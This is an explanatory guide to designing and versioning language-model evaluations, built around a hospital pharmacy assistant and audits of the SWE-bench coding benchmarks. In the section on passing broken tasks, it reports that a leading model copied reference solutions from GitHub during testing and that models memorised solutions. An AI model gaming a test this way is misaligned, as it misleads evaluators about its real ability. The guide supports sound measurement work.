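# Development sets, held-out tests and shared benchmarks in evaluating language models

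## Three kinds of test and the question each answers

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text in reply to what a user types. Developers, buyers and regulators evaluate a model mostly by giving it questions whose answers they already know and counting how many it gets right. A count that is useful for one purpose may be nearly worthless for another.

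Suppose a hospital group is building an assistant to answer its pharmacists' questions about drug doses. The team rents a language model from a large developer, writes instructions for it and connects it to a search tool. The team has also written 1,200 test questions, four from each of 300 drug leaflets. During development, the team wants to know whether a given change helps, such as a new instruction to check the patient's kidney function before stating a dose. Before anyone relies on the assistant, the group wants to know how often the finished system will be right on questions that nobody has yet tried on it. When the model's contract comes up for renewal, someone will ask whether a rival's model would do better.

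### Items, graders, protocols and scores

An item is one test question or task, together with what a grader needs to judge the answer. One of the team's items might ask for the highest daily dose of a certain antibiotic in an adult with severe kidney disease, and carry the answer "500 mg once a day" along with the line of the leaflet that supports it. The whole collection of items, with its graders, instructions and records under one version number, is an evaluation set. (Some guidance uses that phrase for the final test alone.)

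The grader is the program, person or model that decides whether an answer is correct. If the assistant correctly replies "half a gram every 24 hours", a program that compares strings of characters will mark it wrong. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem, which is that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Evaluators can avoid it by using multiple-choice questions, which a simple program can mark but which limit what an item can ask. They can also pay experts, who are slow and expensive, or use a second language model as the grader, which will make its own errors. The pharmacy team would probably choose a model and have its pharmacists check a sample of the verdicts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language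 Models* (2026), guidance from an international AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that check.

The protocol is everything fixed about a run except the model: the prompts (the text that goes to the model, including instructions), the tools, the settings that control randomness, the number of attempts, the grader and the way of averaging. Changing the protocol can change a score substantially. Biderman and colleagues ran the same models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common styles of prompt. Switching from one style to the other raised Mistral-7B's score from 50% to 72% and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38% to 27%. A score is the share of items that a grader marked correct under one particular protocol, so a score quoted without its protocol is incomplete.

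### Three roles

The development set, often called a validation set, holds the items that a team may look at and score as often as it likes while it improves the system. The pharmacy team puts 900 of its questions there. It runs the assistant with and without the kidney instruction and finds that, say, 41 wrong answers have become right and 12 right answers have become wrong. It then reads those 12. The team now knows that the change helps on balance, and where it hurts. After fifty such changes, however, the development score can't reliably predict how the assistant will do on new questions, because the team has kept whatever happened to suit those 900 items.

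For the forecast, the team needs a final test, also called a held-out test, made up of items that it keeps out of all development and scores only after it has finalized the system and the procedure. The other 300 questions, all four from each of 75 leaflets, are this test. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a course handbook, advises using such data only once if possible. The result also applies only to the exact system tested. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, points out that if builders refit a model on more data after choosing it, the refitted model has not been independently assessed unless another untouched test exists. Similarly, if the hospital's supplier replaces the rented model with a newer version a month after the test, the new version may well be better, but the old score is not evidence that it is.

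The hospital cannot use either set to compare its model with models that only other people have tested. Shared benchmarks are evaluation sets with a common procedure, which many groups run so that they can compare scores. MMLU, a well-known example, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The team could also run several suppliers' models on its own questions, and that may be the better comparison for its purposes. It should use development items for this, as for any other choice. But the team cannot run its 1,200 questions on a model it has no access to, and that model may already have a score on a public benchmark.

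Shared benchmarks are most useful for ranking models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reports that rankings of image-recognition models largely carried over from one dataset to another, even to one that researchers had designed to be as different as possible, but accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets. So if one supplier's model scores 92% on a public medical benchmark and a rival's scores 88%, the hospital has some reason to expect the first to do better on its own questions too, but very little reason to expect it to score 92%. Rankings are also less reliable than they used to be. Many language-model benchmarks combine results from numerous tasks into a single ranking, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order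 at the top.

How a team uses a set of questions determines which of these roles it plays. If the team tries thirty prompts on a public benchmark of licensing-exam questions for pharmacists and keeps the one that scores highest, the benchmark has become a development set. The team cannot fairly compare the winning score with those of groups that ran the benchmark once with the standard prompt, or use it to predict performance on the wards. *Model validation in machine learning* likewise treats data that builders use to decide when to stop training a network as development data, "whatever it is called". A team can move a final test into its development set, but it cannot reverse the change because people will not forget items they have already worked on.

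### How far chance can move a score

Suppose the final test comes out at 270 correct answers of 300, or 90%. Another 300 questions of the same kind would almost certainly have given a slightly different figure, perhaps 88% or 91%, with no change in the assistant at all. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error, which comes from testing on a limited sample. For a plain share of correct answers the formula is

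standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n ),

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. With p = 0.9 and n = 300, the quantity under the root is 0.09 / 300 = 0.0003, and the standard error is about 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. When a test has many items, chance errors follow a bell curve closely enough that about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The 95% interval therefore reaches 3.4 points to either side of the score, from about 87% to about 93%. If the team could repeat the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, roughly 95 in 100 of the intervals it computed would contain the assistant's true rate on questions of that kind. Evan Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), suggests that every reported score should carry its standard error and the number of questions.

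Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the team would need 1,200 final-test questions instead of 300 to halve it. Very small tests are close to useless. *Model validation in machine learning* describes a test with 18 examples, on which one random division of the data can produce 17 correct (94.4%) and another 14 (77.8%).

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and the pharmacy team's are not quite. If the assistant misreads a leaflet, it will probably miss more than one of the four questions from it. In the worst case, the four answers are always all right or all wrong. The 300 items then carry no more information than 75 would, the standard error doubles to about 3.5 points, and the interval widens to between 83% and 97%. The true standard error is presumably somewhere between the simple estimate and this worst case. On popular tests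 with grouped questions, Miller found that the corrected standard error could be more than three times the simple one.

An interval of this kind covers only errors that more questions would reduce. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, separates two inferences that people conflate when they read a score. The first is from the items in the test to more items of the same kind, and the standard error measures its uncertainty due to chance. The second is from the items to an ability, or to performance in real use. A pharmacist on a night shift may leave out the patient's weight, misspell the drug or ask about two drugs at once. If the 1,200 tidy questions contain nothing like that, then a score of 90% with a narrow interval is a precise estimate of something slightly different from the model's accuracy in real use.

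Chance error also explains how a shared benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for anyone to tell them apart. For years, researchers tested new methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that usually has 10,000 test images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, which leaves about 13 wrong images. The standard error at that level is between three and four images. A method that misses 13 and one that misses 17 may differ only by chance, so the benchmark can no longer rank them, though it can still identify a method that does badly.

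### From divided data to models that have read the web

Testing models on data they were not trained on is almost as old as machine learning. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Benjamin Recht trace the practice to a set of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers that Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned at Bell Labs in 1959. Woody Bledsoe, who doubted their analysis of his method, asked for the data, trained on 40 writers and tested on the other 10, perhaps the first time anyone had done so. His error rate was about 60%; another researcher, using the same division, got 41.7%. By the mid-1990s, textbooks on neural networks were describing a third portion of data, separate from the training and test data, for choosing settings. Government agencies had meanwhile begun to run common tests for whole fields. For the speech-recognition tests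 of March 1987, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers had planned a collection of recordings with about half for training and the rest split between a "Development Test" and an "Evaluation Test" portion. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, forbade entrants to tune their systems on the test sentences. The first round was less strict in other ways, since the sentences came from the Development Test portion and each site could use its own scoring software. Pallett also allowed entrants to reuse the sentences to show the effect of different designs, and conceded that such extensive reuse amounted to training on them. The first Text Retrieval Conference, in 1992, was stricter in one of its two tasks. Harman, in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)*, describes 25 systems that searched the same documents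 for the same topics; for standing searches, entrants had to submit their queries to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before it released the test documents. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), in which developers submit their models and NIST runs them on data that it does not release.

All these arrangements assumed that a system's builders knew what they had trained it on. That assumption fails for language models, whose developers begin with pretraining, a long first stage in which the model learns to predict text drawn from much of the public web. Hardt observes that evaluators no longer know what a model was trained on before the test and cannot control it. Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items or their answers, in training or during the test itself. It can put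 a weaker model ahead of a stronger one just because the weaker model's training data contained more material like the test.

The pharmacy team's rented model has very likely learned from many drug leaflets, since they are public. This is fine, because knowing what leaflets contain is part of the job. It would be a problem if the team's own questions and answer key were posted online and ended up in a later model's training data, because that model could then repeat the key without being able to answer a differently worded question about the same drug.

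The team's work has also changed. Adapting a system used to mean training it on data that everyone recognised as training data. The pharmacy team instead edits a page of English instructions and leaves the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets, unchanged. It still needs to hold out some questions, because picking the best of forty prompts by score fits the prompt to the questions used for scoring. The Cambridge handbook calls for separate development data wherever someone might alter the set-up after a first test, which covers nearly every project of this sort. NAAIMES lists tuning prompts on the same items that supply the reported result among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work, and suggests holding back 20 to 30% of the items as a starting point. The team's 300 held-out questions, out of 1,200, fall within that range, but they will give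 a fair estimate only if nobody consults them while rewriting the instructions.

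## What a versioned evaluation set contains

The pharmacy team's 300 held-out questions are useful only while the team knows which 300 they are, who has seen them and whether anyone has changed them. A spreadsheet of questions and answers records none of this, so the team has to write it down, preferably while building the set, because people soon forget why they worded a question as they did.

### From the claim to the grader

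The team should start with the claim that the score is meant to support. NAAIMES asks evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose or run an evaluation. They should then define what they want to measure, state what falls outside it, and measure any distinct components separately. The pharmacy team might write: "Given a question about adult dosing that one of our 300 leaflets answers, the assistant states the correct dose." This claim excludes children, drug interactions, and drugs with no leaflet in the collection. It also covers two abilities, finding the right leaflet and reading it correctly, so it would help to log which leaflet the assistant opened and score that too.

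Each item needs a permanent identifier that the team never reuses, even after deleting the item. It also needs a source and a date, because manufacturers revise their leaflets and a dose that was correct may be wrong within months. Finally, each item needs a group, here the leaflet, so the team can tell which questions are related when it divides the set and calculates standard errors.

The pharmacy team's reference answer is a dose, but coding tasks rarely have a single right answer, so benchmarks use tests to check solutions instead. In SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, a model receives the code of a real open-source project and a report of a problem, and must write a patch, a change to the code that fixes the problem. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that human reviewers checked, and SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan,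 Da and colleagues, 2026) lists what one such task contains: an instruction, a frozen copy of the computing environment with the code as it stood before the fix, the human programmers' own patch, hidden tests, lists of the tests that count, and a verifier, a program that runs the tests and reads the results. The paper calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails.

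Nobody can check every possible solution, but two partial checks take little effort. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the human patch passes and an empty patch fails on every task in their revised benchmark. The pharmacy team can do the same by giving its grader the answer key, which should score 100%, and a set of blank answers, which should score zero.

The grader belongs in the set, either as code or as a rubric (written marking rules) with the exact model that applies it. Any prompts and tools that the evaluation supplies, such as the wording that introduces each question, also belong in the set. The assistant's own instructions and search tool are part of the system being tested, so the team records them with each run instead.

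### One item's record

The record for one of the team's questions might look like this (the drug is invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PH-0466 |
| Question | What is the highest daily dose of exemplacillin for an adult with a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min? |
| Source | Exemplacillin leaflet, revision of 3 March 2026, dosage section, line 14 |
| Group | Leaflet 117 (with PH-0465, PH-0467 and PH-0468) |
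| Written and checked | 12 May 2026, pharmacist A; 19 May 2026, pharmacist B |
| Reference answer | 500 mg once a day |
| Marking rule | Accept equivalent units and wording, such as "half a gram every 24 hours". Mark wrong if the answer also offers a higher dose. |
| Split | Development (tuning set) |
| Known faults | Version 1.0.0 said "severe kidney disease" and gave no clearance figure. Fixed in 1.0.1. |
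| Access | Evaluation team and assistant's developers; not for posting online |
| Hash of leaflet file | SHA-256, beginning 4b7e91 |

Creatinine clearance measures how well the kidneys work. Leaflets differ on where "severe" disease begins, so under the original wording an assistant could have given a defensible answer and been marked wrong. Because the team keeps a record of the old fault, it can explain why its scores on this item changed in May or June.

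When a fault can't be fixed quickly, the record should say what the evaluators did about it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how that research group runs the benchmark, explains that Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. Some need network access, and others depend on incompatible software. Epoch calculates that including them would lower a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model solved all the other tasks and none of these, and probably by far less. Other groups have left out different numbers of tasks, so scores reported for the same benchmark can come from slightly different tests. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

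Access rules can differ within a single benchmark. Scale Labs describes *SWE-Bench Pro* as having 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of start-up companies, and 858 are held back for Scale's own later analysis. The pharmacy team needs only two levels of access. The developers can read the 900 development items, and a named person outside the development team keeps the 300 final items.

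A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different string. If the team hashes the final questions and answer key when it seals them, and gives the hashes to someone outside the team, it can later show that the files are unchanged without revealing any questions. The set also includes a change log, which lists every alteration with its date, the reason for it and its likely effect on scores.

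### What each run must record

A score comes from a run, and the same evaluation set can give different scores on Monday and Friday. NAAIMES recommends keeping far more than the average. For each run, the pharmacy team would save:

- the exact version of the model and the company serving it, since two providers may run the same model with different limits on text length, or with its parameters rounded to save memory
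- the assistant's instructions and tools
- the settings, including randomness, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and how much reasoning the model could do before answering
- the version of the evaluation set, and the commit of the evaluation code (the identifier that version-control software gives to each saved state of a program)
- the computing environment, with its limits on time, memory and network access
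- full logs of what went into the model and what came out, and the same for the grader if that is also a model
- the purpose of the run: debugging, development or final test.

The computing environment is worth recording because, without that record and the full logs, a crash in the testing software is easy to mistake for a failure by the model. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they found that one testing program, when its number of parallel workers was not fixed, started as many as 128 on small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran". They capped it at four workers on 239 tasks.

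The purpose of a run is easy to omit from the record and hard to reconstruct later. If a team has run its assistant 60 times and reports one score, readers need to know whether it came from the planned final run or the highest-scoring of the 60. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) goes further and labels each result as confirmatory, secondary but planned in advance, exploratory, or emphasis chosen afterwards. The study compared ways of letting a model stop computing early, and ran its main test once, on 8,517 sealed questions. One method won under the main rule for choosing settings and lost under another. The labels show that Pagadala fixed the main rule before running the sealed test, but only after exploratory work on development data had suggested which method it would favour.

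### Version numbers and old scores

Semantic versioning is a software convention that gives each release a number in three parts, such as 2.1.3. The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) applies it to evaluations. The major number, on the left, goes up when evaluators make a significant change to the design. The minor number, in the middle, goes up for additions and adjustments, and the patch number, on the right, for bug fixes. Applied to the pharmacy set, the rule would give roughly this:

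| Change | Number that goes up | Can old scores still be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the documentation | Patch | Yes |
| Reword one ambiguous development question | Patch | Nearly; one item in 900 is worth 0.1 points |
| Make the grader accept "half a gram" for "500 mg" | Patch | Not until the team regrades the old answers |
| Add 100 questions from 25 new leaflets | Minor | Only on the original 1,200 |
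| Replace single questions with whole conversations | Major | No |

The third row shows a weakness in the rule, because correcting a grader is a bug fix but may change a score by several points. SWE-Bench Pro's original verifier could not apply its hidden tests if the model had edited a file that the tests also changed, and it failed 44 runs by two models for this reason. After Dan and colleagues repaired the verifier, no runs by the same models failed for this reason.

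Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 evaluation tasks hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, handles this with two numbering systems. For the library as a whole, its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* counts a fix to a scorer as a patch. Each task also has its own version, such as 3-A. Under the library's *Task Versioning*, the number goes up whenever new results may not be comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users must call the task differently. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, but scores from 3-B and 4-B may not be. The pharmacy team could copy this system, or count any change that could alter more than a handful of grades as major.

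Epoch's change log for SWE-bench Verified is a good example. On 12 February 2026, Epoch upgraded the computing environments, the limits on how much text a model could use, and the software that connects models to the tasks. It called the result version 2.0.0 and retested key models, whose scores improved significantly. By 6 March it had made three smaller changes, reaching version 2.0.3, and noted for each that it did not expect the change to affect existing scores. Epoch's default chart shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards.

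Running the same models on both versions shows how much the change to the test affected their scores. Suppose model A scored 84% on version 1 of the pharmacy set and a newer model, B, scores 91% on version 2. The seven-point gap reflects both a better model and a changed test. If the team runs model A on version 2 and gets 88%, B leads by three points on the same test, and the other four points came from the change. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends doing this for every model in the comparison but warns that it can be expensive. The team could also run model B on version 1, and Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how.

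A repair does not help all models equally, so adding four points to all the other old scores would save money but could make some of them wrong. A model that tends to write doses in grams would gain more from the corrected grader than one that writes them in milligrams. The team should score several models, from weak to strong, on both versions and check whether the shift is about the same for all of them. If only the grader has changed, the team can regrade the saved answers without running any model again, which is a good reason to keep full logs.

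### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks offer the best evidence of how many faults a careful team should expect. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had unfair tests and vague instructions. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models had reached a limit or the remaining tasks were faulty.

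OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

That is 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share may be higher, since the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. The audit was also more likely to find tests that reject good patches than tests that accept bad ones, because tasks that models failed were more likely to be among the 138 reviewed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because it also found that models had memorized some of the solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

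OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports a second audit. This time an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents that could read the project's code and run its tests examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. They marked 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

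Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so both may have missed faults. But the engineers saw only tasks the filter had already flagged, and people who expect faults may find too many. The agents' and engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged. I am therefore wary of treating "about 30%" as a precise measurement.

OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four types. One is overly strict tests, which require details that the instruction doesn't mention. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. A pharmacy grader that accepts only the exact characters "500 mg" has the same fault. Another type is underspecified prompts, which omit something that the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably infer. In another Verified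 task, the tests check all three problems that the original programmers fixed in a mathematical function, but the task describes only one. A pharmacy question has this fault if it omits the patient's kidney function and the answer in the key is correct only for a patient with severe kidney disease.

Low-coverage tests check too little. Dan and colleagues describe a task in which the model must add a cache, a store of recent results. The tests cover only error cases, so a cache that never stores anything passes. A pharmacy grader would have the same flaw if it checked for "500 mg" but not for the "four times a day" after it. Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

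Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three types mostly lower them, so the share of broken tasks isn't enough to tell whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low.

### How a model can pass a broken task

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 10.3 points of its score, or about 75 tasks, came from broken tasks. The minimum is 7.7 points with the agents' figure of 27.4% and 14.4 points with the engineers' 34.1%. These minimums assume the model solved every sound task. If 30% of the tasks are broken and it solved 90% of the sound ones, it would have earned 63 points from sound tasks and 17.3 from broken tasks.

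Low-coverage tests can be only part of the explanation. An incomplete patch can pass them, but the engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for only 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, at least 5 of the 14.4 points must have come from tasks with some other main fault. The agents put low coverage at 4.1%, which likewise leaves at least 3.6 of the 7.7 points to tasks with other main faults.

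A model can pass an overly strict test honestly, by happening to make the same choice as the original programmers. Such matches are more likely because models have learned the conventions that programmers follow. The model may also have memorized the original fix. During the February audit, OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Alternatively, the model may have found the fix during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it had passed, and that it passed only 237 of those tasks once they blocked GitHub. Reviewers also make mistakes, so some of the tasks may not have been broken.

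Labels showing which tasks are sound would help to separate these explanations, because anyone could then score a model on those tasks alone and read its patches for the others. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its finding without such labels. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to carry an audit trail that gives what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

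Even on a sound task, a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, might reject a patch that passes the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench's automated grades with maintainers' decisions. On a scale where the human-written patches score 100%, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 points below the automated score. Maintainers may reject code for reasons that no test checks, such as poor readability, so faulty tests may not explain the whole gap.

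### Outside audits and the makers' revision

Outside checks are valuable because OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in how people measure them. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked only for overly strict tests. They gave two language models from different companies each task's instruction and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered "no". On 206 tasks already known to be too strict or not, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

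The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is higher than OpenAI's estimate for all faults combined. Part of the difference may be because OpenAI's agents could read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a detail that the instruction leaves open, while Aggarwal and Hu's judges could not. Aggarwal and Hu also measured the 4% false-alarm rate only on SWE-bench Verified.

Aggarwal and Hu's most useful evidence comes from repairing the tests. They had a model loosen the strict requirements in the flagged Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to raise some submissions' scores by 12 points. Loosening a test can also let bad patches through, so they also loosened the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The original tests therefore probably rejected well under 61% of the patches wrongly, though still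 a large share.

Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, took a random sample of 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge the patches. VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Thirty tasks is a small sample, even with repeated runs, and Datacurve was judging a competitor. *TestJack* (2026) found faults in DeepSWE too, with underspecified prompts in 29 of its 113 tasks, even though the tasks were written from scratch.

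Scale AI responded by revising the benchmark. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI published SWE-Bench Pro V2, which cites OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, changing or removing 66% in all. Not all of these tasks had necessarily been giving wrong grades. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that run and read the tests. Unstated requirements, the fault closest to OpenAI's complaint, accounted for 141 tasks, or 19% of the original set.

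When a test required something that the instruction left out, engineers added it to the instruction and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then solved the task from the new text, and the edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed. The pharmacy team could use the same method, giving each reworded question to a pharmacist who has not seen the answer key. The method is slow, though, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task.

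On the 642 tasks that remain, the best system scores 99.4%. The 19-point rise from the earlier 80.3% does not reflect only better models, because the tasks, the grading and the rules on network access also changed. Some of the rise clearly came from the repairs. Before the engineers edited the instructions for 27 tasks, every model configuration had failed 18 of those tasks; afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15 of them.

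Dan and colleagues also found that strong models are good at exposing faults in tasks. In one audit, they compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference patch. In another, they ran capable models on the tasks, examined the failures, and flagged 39 tasks that the comparison had missed. If several good models give the same "wrong" dose on one of the pharmacy team's development items, a pharmacist should reread the leaflet before the team counts the answer as an error.

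## Dividing the examples and working on the development set

Each pharmacy question's record has a line for its split, and the team needs to fill it in before anyone starts improving the assistant. The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES offers a starting point. Evaluators put two to five items in an exploratory set, which they read by hand to see how the model behaves. They put 70 to 80% in a tuning set, on which they choose prompts, settings and tools, and the remaining 20 to 30% in the final test. The sets share no items, and nobody looks at the final test during tuning. The pharmacy team's division might look like this:

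| Part | Leaflets | Items | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | 1 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Tuning set | 224 | 896 | 74.7% |
| Final test | 75 | 300 | 25% |

NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that absolute numbers usually matter more. A team with 40,000 questions would gain little from tuning on 30,000 of them. A team with 60 would have only 15 for its final test, so a single answer would move the score by almost seven points. That team should write more questions before it worries about percentages.

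The size of the final test can also depend on the smallest subgroup to be examined separately. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing translation in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia and Angola, with 420 development items and 180 blind ones. Its makers chose 30% for the blind set, instead of the usual 20%, to get about nine blind items for each linguistic phenomenon. They consider nine a working minimum and don't intend to present scores for single phenomena as main results. They also draw the blind items so that each phenomenon, text length and subject area has about the same share of the blind set as of the whole. If 60 of the pharmacy team's leaflets are for drugs whose dose depends on kidney function, the team can likewise deliberately draw 15 of them for the final test.

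### Keeping related items together

The team draws whole leaflets because the four questions from one leaflet are related. Suppose it had assigned questions at random, and PH-0466 had gone to the tuning set while PH-0467, from the same leaflet, had gone to the final test. A developer reading failures in the tuning set might notice that the search tool garbles that leaflet's kidney table, and fix the tool. PH-0467 depends on the same table, so it would now pass too. The final score would then include a leaflet whose problem the team had already fixed, even though no developer had seen PH-0467.

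A random draw would expose nearly the whole final test in this way. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives a formula for the expected share of test items that have at least one sibling on the other side:

exposed share = 1 − (1 − d)^(V − 1),

where d is the share of items used for development and V is the number of items from each source. For the pharmacy set, d is 0.75 and V is 4. A test question escapes only if its three siblings all land in the test as well, and the chance of that is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. About 295 of the 300 final questions would therefore have a sibling in development.

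The same paper measured the effect. Eight language models each turned 4,206 Bangla sentences into a few emojis, and a simple classifier learned to predict each sentence's emotion from the emojis. When the researchers split the rows at random, the classifier scored 0.630 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept all eight versions of a sentence on the same side of the split, it scored 0.598. The top-ranked model also changed, from Mistral-Large to Gemma-3-27B.

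The inflation varies between methods. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested programs that sort purchases into categories and found that a leaking split overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points. Repairing the split lowered accuracy most for a method that copies the label of the most similar training example, while a fine-tuned language model lost 3.4 points on the same data. Readers therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

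In both studies the programs trained directly on the development rows. The pharmacy team doesn't train its model, so siblings can help only through changes the developers make, and the inflation might be smaller. The inflation would grow if the team pasted solved tuning questions into the prompt as examples, because the assistant could copy an answer about the same leaflet.

Manufacturers revise leaflets and hospitals buy new drugs, so the hospital needs to know how the assistant handles a leaflet that nobody has tuned it on. The grouped score measures this, though it probably slightly underestimates performance on the 225 leaflets in the development set. A random split measures performance on new questions about leaflets the team has already worked on, which might be close to what the hospital wants if its list of drugs never changed.

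Researchers have made this mistake with language models too. ScientistQA, a dataset used in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), often has several questions about the same scientist, and an ordinary 80/20 split puts that person on both sides. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that rows related to test rows had inflated earlier results, and that a program now confirms that no question appears on both sides. The pharmacy team could add a few lines of code that stop the run if any leaflet number occurs in two parts.

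### Hidden relatives and dates

Grouping examples by leaflet may not be enough. A drug's tablets and injection have separate leaflets that share much of their text, as do two manufacturers' versions of the same generic drug. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship identification in Romanian texts, handles a similar problem by giving each source text a group identifier, which all parts of a multipart work share. It then keeps all fragments from a group in the same split. The pharmacy team could group its leaflets by active ingredient.

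Shared templates are easier to miss. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of school mathematics problems by changing details in templates. The templates come in three difficulty levels, all based on the same 100 original questions. Qiu first divided the templates separately within each level, so no template was on both sides. But templates based on the same original question could still be on opposite sides. In 20 such divisions, the smaller side covered 32 to 37 original questions, and 28 to 37 of them were also on the other side. When Qiu split by original question instead, the study's main prediction changed only from 3.48 to 3.49. The overlap had therefore had little effect on that result, but Qiu had to redo the split to find this out.

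Templates also reduce how much a test can reveal. With 100 problems from 100 templates, Qiu found that the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2. An approximate rule from survey sampling says that grouping multiplies the standard error by

√( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ),

where m is the number of items from each source and ρ measures how alike the results within a source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For the pharmacy test m is 4. If ρ were 0.3, the factor would be about 1.4, and the standard error would rise from 1.7 points to about 2.4. Qiu's estimates of ρ were 0.74 for the mathematics templates and only 0.04 for the software projects in SWE-bench Verified, so the team shouldn't guess. It can estimate ρ from the tuning set and decide, before sealing the final test, whether 75 leaflets are enough.

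Exact matching won't find all the related examples. *KinyaMed* (2026), a dataset built from medical phrases, puts two phrases on the same side of the split whenever one contains the other, since a model trained on the longer phrase has already seen the shorter one. A check for identical strings would miss this overlap. *KinyaMed* also reports three bugs in its check that silently lost or misassigned rows. The largest involved phrases that ended in sentence punctuation, which were 57 of the 100 written at the time. The pharmacy team could blank out drug names and numbers, have a program list the most similar questions across the split, and ask a pharmacist to read the closest pairs.

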